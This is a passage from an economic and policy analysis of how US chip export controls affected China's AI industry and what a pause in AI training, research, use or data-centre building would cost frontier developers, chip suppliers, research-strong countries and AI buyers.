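Chinese laboratories also learned to train good models with fewer chips. DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. The Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) treats this as proof of China's skill at using limited resources efficiently, but adds that DeepSeek probably also drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's outputs or through staff conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

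Laboratories can partly catch up without any special skill. CNAS cites research showing that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese laboratory has 1/3.5 of its rival's compute. On that trend, it could match the rival's model about 14 months later (8 × log₂3.5 ≈ 14). The actual lag has averaged seven months, so other factors such as distillation and smuggled chips have probably helped.

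Chinese insiders acknowledge that distillation helped. Anthropic quotes a state-owned news outlet that called it the "back door" that Chinese laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said it saved them from building their own supplies of training data. Anthropic has an interest here, since it competes with these laboratories and they are copying its models.

A company with too few chips to serve the world can also publish its model's weights, so that customers can run the model on their own chips. In May 2026 Anthropic thought Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models private, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

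### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make its processors. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 measure total computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chips produced** | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| **Total computing power** | 880,000 H100 equivalents | 23 million H100 equivalents |
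| **Transistors per square millimetre** | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's output is nearly double the 800,000 chips it made in 2025, but it provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Its newest chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. These figures cover only Huawei and Nvidia, and both China and the United States have other chip designers.

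The controls hold back Huawei's chips because SMIC, which makes them, cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. It instead builds up each pattern in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its transistors are half as dense as those in Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use HBM made in China. Another 750,000 will make do with slower memory, and the rest will need stockpiled or smuggled parts. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI breaks that gap into two factors:

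- In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is about 200 times as large.
- In 2028 the two factors would be 11 and 9, so its output would be about 100 times as large.

China would thus solve much of its memory problem, but its processors would fall further behind. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei's output that year would be at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

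Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system will link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, but distant chips in such a large system communicate more slowly. Huawei's software is also immature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia's chips.

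The gap is smaller for some of the work of running AI models for users, where memory speed matters more than processor speed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar.

### What did the shortage cost China?

By most estimates, recent Chinese models trail US models by less than the average gap since 2023, so they have not fallen steadily further behind under the controls. But that average covers only the period after the controls began, so it cannot be used to estimate how close Chinese developers would have been without them.

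Chinese companies can still serve many people. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. But the number of users doesn't show how much AI each one gets. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China and a quarter of its population, it has about 36 times as much compute per person, although American chips also serve many foreigners. This shortage does little harm to chatbots that write short answers, but more to AI agents that work for hours.

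China is short of chips rather than data centres. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and America has 56, only 2.3 times as much. These totals include ordinary data centres, but they suggest that China could quickly install many more AI chips if it could get them.

The controls have had a mixed effect on investment. Chinese companies could not spend money on the restricted chips, but the state spent more on domestic chipmaking. China's national chip fund has close to $100 billion, according to CNAS. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls spurred both government and industry to build domestic capacity, though it found no comprehensive data on how fast this was happening. Some of the money would have earned more elsewhere if Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's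 chips.

China's chip shortage also limits exports. Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand and plans to sell few AI chips abroad, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), although The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Chinese models have spread much more widely than Chinese chips because customers can run them on foreign chips.

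Any effect on China's overall growth is probably too small to see. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, half of that depends on frontier models, and China gets those models seven months late, the loss would be about 0.15% of GDP, or roughly $30 billion. China's property slump could easily hide a loss of that size. The estimate is too high if China would have trailed even without the controls, and too low if a lack of chips also kept firms from using existing models.

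### Did the controls work?

Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell further behind, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues that without them China would have had everything it needed to match or beat American AI. Its best evidence comes from executives in China. Those at leading laboratories blame the controls for their shortage of compute, and one at a large cloud company said that supplying controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These executives have commercial reasons to want better chips, but they know more than anyone about what the shortage prevents.

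CNAS, which does not sell AI, agrees that compute remains decisive. Citing Lennart Heim's work for RAND, it argues that efficient models such as R1 do not change this, because a country with more chips can use the same methods on a larger scale and run more experiments to find better ones. In July 2025, CNAS expected the gap in AI capabilities to widen as the controls took effect, but warned that smuggling was eroding the American lead. More than a year later, most measures do not show a wider gap.

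*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars and helped drive China towards self-sufficiency. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as saying that the controls had accelerated the development of Chinese technology, and predicts that the chip shortage will ease as domestic production grows. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, similarly said in 2025 that the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

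Xu has since announced that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026, in Russian). Nvidia could hardly sell there, so this shows that Huawei filled a gap, but not that its chips are as good. Beijing helped create that gap. In September 2025 its internet regulator told leading companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. China therefore chose to accept some of the recent shortage for the sake of self-reliance. Anthropic also points out that Beijing began subsidising its chip industry years before the controls.

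The controls seem to have encouraged China to buy and make more of its own chips, as critics argue, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that these chips will not make up for the lost supply before 2030. Supporters are right that the controls have left China short of chips, but they have much less evidence that the shortage has held back its AI models.

Timing may be part of the explanation. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argued that China could gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training clusters for a while, but that smuggled and second-best chips would no longer be enough once a single model needed millions of chips. Satellite images suggest this point may be near. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment on the roofs of one of China's largest AI sites to estimate its compute at 81,000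 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the compute at the largest American site. Chinese laboratories may have more compute in hidden or foreign data centres that the images missed.

### What can a country considering a pause learn from this?

China's experience under chip controls resembles a cap on research compute more than a halt to training. Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese laboratory has 29% of the compute of an American one. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would leave their example company with about 23% of its research compute, which is not far below that. Leading Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier and kept hundreds of millions of users, so a cap of that size would not necessarily destroy an industry.

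But Chinese companies were following a leader. They could study American research, query American models and, for much of the time, rent or buy American chips. If the United States adopted a cap while it was ahead, its laboratories would have nobody to copy until a rival passed them. They could then catch up in the same way, perhaps more easily if Chinese companies still published their weights. China's record suggests that a country can catch up to within a few months of a leader, but not yet that a country short of compute can overtake one.

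A ban on training could do damage that China avoided. Chinese researchers kept training new models under the controls, and the shortage of chips gave them a reason to find methods that needed less computing power. Researchers under a ban would lose that practice. The Chinese government also treated the shortage as a foreign attack and spent heavily to overcome it. Voters and companies might not work as hard to recover from a slowdown that their own government had ordered, though that government could end it at any time.

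A shortage of compute may also hurt a country more from now on than it has hurt China over the past four years, because people did most AI research in that period and China had plenty of good researchers. As AI takes over more of the research, a country that limited its compute in 2027 could fall behind faster than China did after 2022.

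## Which countries and which kinds of pause would cost the most?

China has its own frontier developers, its own chip factories and a huge home market, so its record under chip controls is a poor guide for most other countries. The cost of a pause would depend on the country's role in the AI industry, what it could import during the pause, and which activities the pause covers.

### What could a frontier developer import?

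In the United States or China, a limit on training would stop work on new frontier models. American firms could make up part of the loss by running Chinese open-weight models. Chinese firms would have fewer foreign models to use instead, because the leading American companies do not sell their models in China, but the lack of American competition would also protect Chinese developers' sales at home.

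Neither America nor China would lose much of its leverage over other countries at first. A pause on research would leave America's data centres running and its control over chip exports intact. China would still dominate critical mineral processing, a strength that Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy point out in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper.

### Why would an American pause hurt Taiwan and South Korea?

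Suppliers such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose little by banning the training of frontier models at home, because few of their companies try to train them. They would lose far more if their customers paused. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. Taiwan and South Korea make up 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, according to a Korean report on the same IMF outlook by 김 (2026), *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향*.

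Capital Economics expects an American pullback to hurt these two suppliers most because much of the hardware in American data centres comes from overseas. Many of the factory jobs that depend on American AI spending are therefore in Asia. EconoTimes reports that American equipment production played a larger role during the dot-com boom.

The earlier spending example gives a rough idea of the difference. In it, a pause halved American AI investment, which cut imports and demand for American output by about $170 billion a year each. If Taiwan and South Korea supplied 62% of those imports, they would lose about $105 billion in sales, or 3.5% of their combined GDP of roughly $3 trillion. Their GDP would fall by less than that, because some of the money would have paid for imported parts. Capital Economics estimates that Mexico keeps only about a third of the value of its AI-related exports. Even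 if Taiwan and South Korea kept only that share, they would lose about 1.2% of GDP, compared with 0.5% for the United States. The loss would be smaller if other customers bought the chips.

Recent growth figures also show how much these countries depend on the boom. In the first quarter of 2026, growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's forecasts by 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to drop from 10.7% in 2026 to 4.3% in 2027 even without a pause.

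In October the IMF modelled a bust in which investors lose confidence in AI and both American investment and Asian exports fall. This would cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report on the IMF's meetings. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast. It included AI programs running out of control among the possible triggers, so suppliers could also lose orders because of an accident that a pause would have prevented.

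The Netherlands faces a different risk because its main contribution is ASML's machines, which chipmakers buy when they expect to need more capacity. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines and expects demand to grow by 20%, so it orders 20 more. If a pause lowers expected growth to 10%, it orders only 10. ASML then loses half of those sales even though chip production is still rising.

Suppliers have a lot of leverage, but using it is expensive. Taiwan could slow frontier AI in America within months by refusing to ship chips, but it would lose its most valuable exports. If the Netherlands refused to sell chipmaking machines, the effect on AI would be slower because existing chip factories would keep working.

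### What would Britain, France or Canada lose?

Countries such as Britain have strong AI researchers but few frontier models. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. A limit on training would stop any frontier work in such a country, but local firms could keep buying American and Chinese models, so the economy would lose little output at first. The greater danger is that researchers would leave, as Geoffrey Hinton left Britain in 1978.

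European countries have little compute to bargain with. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana. These countries' influence comes more from expertise, such as Britain's expertise in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that talk of an arms race harms "middle powers" by making AI policy look like a choice between the United States and China. It recommends that each country identify its own strengths and weaknesses in international supply chains. Britain's strengths include finance, professional services and creative industries. These industries mostly need to use AI, so a ban on use would hurt them much more than a limit on training.

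### What would a country that buys its AI lose?

For most countries, the cost of a pause depends mainly on how much they gain from using AI. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates these gains with a model of the world economy. In the model, each country's productivity gain depends on how many of its workers do jobs that AI can affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the technology. The preparedness score runs from 0 to 1 and combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, China 0.64, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34.

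In the more optimistic of two cases, AI raises GDP after ten years by 5.4% in the United States, 4.7% in a group that includes South Korea, Britain and Canada, 4.4% in the European Union and Switzerland, and 3.5% in China. The gain is about 3% in emerging economies and 2.7% in low-income ones. In the pessimistic case, all these gains are about a third as large. If the gains are spread evenly over the decade, a one-year delay in using AI would lower GDP by 0.2–0.5% in the United States and 0.1–0.3% in an emerging economy.

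Those figures are probably too low for a ban today, because the model dates from early 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since. They also cover only the gains from using AI, not the profits from selling models or chips. Some data support the ranking of countries. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compared industries' growth across countries between 2022 and 2023 and found that those relying on knowledge and skilled labour gained most. But this is weak evidence because it covers a single year, when generative AI was new. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) also projects smaller gains for poorer countries because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services. They would therefore lose less from a ban.

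Countries that buy AI from abroad may lose more from being cut off than from pausing. In another of the IMF paper's scenarios, export restrictions halve the productivity gains of emerging and low-income countries other than China. After ten years, their GDP is about one percentage point lower than with full access, roughly three times the loss from a one-year delay in the optimistic case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities, and that a model running in a local data centre falls behind without its provider's updates. Open-weight models that a country has already downloaded are a partial exception, but they will also become outdated.

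Replacing imports with a complete domestic AI industry would be expensive. In *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back*, an analysis for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Mohanty compares this with an open policy that relies on checking foreign systems. Between 2025 and 2035, self-sufficiency would cost Japan an extra $149.7 billion (0.3% of GDP), India $102.5 billion (0.2%) and Singapore $29.1 billion (0.4%). Firms would also adopt AI three to five years later, and Mohanty puts the resulting loss of GDP by 2035 at $58.2 billion for Japan and $54.7 billion for India, on top of the direct costs. A country could avoid much of this cost by running foreign open-weight models on its own computers, but it would still have to import the chips.

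Buyers that host data centres have some leverage because they can tax and regulate them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of such hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could be enough to inflict real costs if the hosts could credibly threaten to switch it off. Few buyers have that much compute today.

### What does delaying a data centre cost?

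Halting construction would delay income from data centres that companies have already planned. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its twelve-year life. A one-year delay would cost its owner about $550 million, which is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled ($441 million) or if typical state tax breaks were withdrawn ($338 million). The centre would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity, but a delay would mostly postpone that revenue.

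The first months of delay are the most expensive. A three-month delay costs $178 million, or about $59 million a month, compared with $46 million a month for a year-long delay. If a halt delayed 10 gigawatts of American data centres by a year, their owners would lose about $55 billion at that year-long rate, or 0.16% of one year's GDP. But owners of existing data centres could gain, because they could charge more while compute was scarce.

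A pause on research could also hurt data-centre owners, even if it didn't delay construction. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a centre's value. If a 5% fall reduces the value by the same amount, an owner who lost that revenue because customers preferred newer foreign models would lose about $850 million, more than a one-year delay would cost.

Companies may also build elsewhere. In the model, the United States ranks second of ten countries for data-centre returns, behind the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay would drop it to fifth, with Finland, Canada and India also ahead. But before counting the effects of the war with Iran, the Emirates' advantage over the United States is only about 3.5% of a centre's value, so a short delay might not make many companies move.

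### Could the country limit the pause to research?

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed in August 2026 that any pacing begin only when automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Companies would then move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work, new applications and serving customers. IFP contrasts this with a broad ban on data centres, which would slow research but also take away compute for other uses.

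A pause like IFP's would cost a frontier developer less than a ban on all research, and it might even help buyers if the spare chips made existing AI cheaper. The saving depends on whether regulators can separate dangerous research from ordinary product development. Companies would have to stop useful work if the definition of dangerous research were too broad, and they could relabel the research and continue if it were too narrow.

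### How do length and conditions change the loss?

Delayed data centres cost money from the first month, but most of the lasting damage would come only with a longer pause, when customers and researchers leave and do not return. A government could limit that damage by ending the pause early if rival countries refused to join.

If a pause costs 0.5% of GDP for each year it lasts, a fixed two-year pause costs 1%. If the government would instead resume after six months unless the rival agrees to join, and there is a 20% chance that the rival joins for the full two years, the expected cost is 0.4% (0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 1%). The country then loses the full 1% only if the rival pauses too, in which case it is less likely to fall behind.

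A deadline gives a rival that wants a joint pause a reason to agree to one, since the race will otherwise resume. But a rival could prolong the talks while it catches up. A country with a 93-day lead would lose it during a six-month pause if its rival kept up its pace. The pausing government would also need to know whether the rival had stopped, which is why IFP wants more work on ways to monitor AI compute.

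### Would investors expect another pause?

A pause could discourage investment after it ended. Suppose investors saw a 30% chance that another pause would delay each new data centre by a year. The expected loss for the Carnegie paper's example centre would be $165 million, almost as much as if a three-month delay were certain. Investors would demand higher returns for this risk even if no second pause ever came, and some would invest in other countries instead. Projects that rely on loans would be especially vulnerable, because a delay adds interest and can make lenders renegotiate or withdraw.

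There is little direct evidence on how large this effect would be. Fear of further restrictions may explain part of the fall in Italian shares during the ChatGPT ban. 凤凰网 reports that two Australian data-centre companies shelved stock-market listings in October 2026 because of volatile markets. This shows that nervousness can delay funding even without a pause.

Announcing the conditions for a pause in advance could reduce uncertainty, although investors might then sell whenever AI came close to meeting them. IFP argues that if serious risks appeared and the government had no plan, public pressure might lead to something much harsher, such as a ban on new data centres. If so, a planned pause could also reassure investors by making the outcome they fear most less likely.

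### Would it be cheaper with allies?

If allies joined a US pause, companies would find it harder to avoid, because they could not simply move their research to London or Toronto. If Finland, Canada and India also delayed their data centres by a year, the United States would probably stay second in the Carnegie ranking. Allied participation would do less to protect US exports, because customers could still choose Chinese models.

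The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could also help keep advanced chips and machines from China, which would make the American lead last longer. But Taiwan and South Korea would give up sales in China while their American customers were ordering less. They might ask for compensation, such as guaranteed orders after the pause, and the United States would then bear more of the cost.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to cooperate on building AI infrastructure, not on pausing. But they say the aim should be to shift relative progress towards democracies, and that the overall build-out need not speed up. A joint slowdown could serve that aim only if it also slowed China, or if the allies had a large enough lead to give some of it up.

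### How do the combinations compare?

In the table, "model" means a published economic model, "example" means a calculation from assumed numbers, and "argument" means reasoning without a direct estimate. "Data" means observed figures, none of them from an actual AI pause. Each country pauses alone except in the last row.

| | Frontier developer | Supplier of chips or machines | Strong research, few frontier models | Mainly a buyer |
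|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research, a few months** | Small, because existing models stay on sale, but the lead may shrink (model) | Almost nothing, because foreign orders continue (argument) | Small, because researchers can wait (argument) | Nothing, because it trains no frontier models (argument) |
| **Research, several years** | Large: about 0.5% of GDP for each year, plus lost customers and researchers (example) | Small, because few of its firms train such models (argument) | Little output, but researchers may leave for good (data from other fields) | Nothing directly (argument) |
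| **Use, one year** | 0.2–0.5% of GDP in the United States, 0.1–0.4% in China (model) | 0.2–0.5% of GDP in South Korea (model) | 0.2–0.5% of GDP in Britain and Canada (model) | 0.1–0.3% of GDP in emerging economies (model) |
| **Data-centre building, one year** | About $550 million for each 100 megawatts (model) | Small, because foreign data centres still need its products (argument) | Small, because it has few large AI data centres (data) | Small if it can rent compute abroad (argument) |
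| **Research, several years, with the United States and its allies** | Less than alone, because companies and staff have fewer places to go (argument) | 1.2–3.5% of GDP a year in Taiwan and South Korea if American AI investment halves (example using trade data) | Less than alone, because American laboratories cannot offer the forbidden work either (argument) | Better models arrive later, unless it buys Chinese ones (argument) |

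The suppliers' loss in the last row is the largest figure in the table, and it depends heavily on assuming that American AI investment halves. If companies kept buying chips to serve customers during the pause, Taiwan and South Korea might lose very little.
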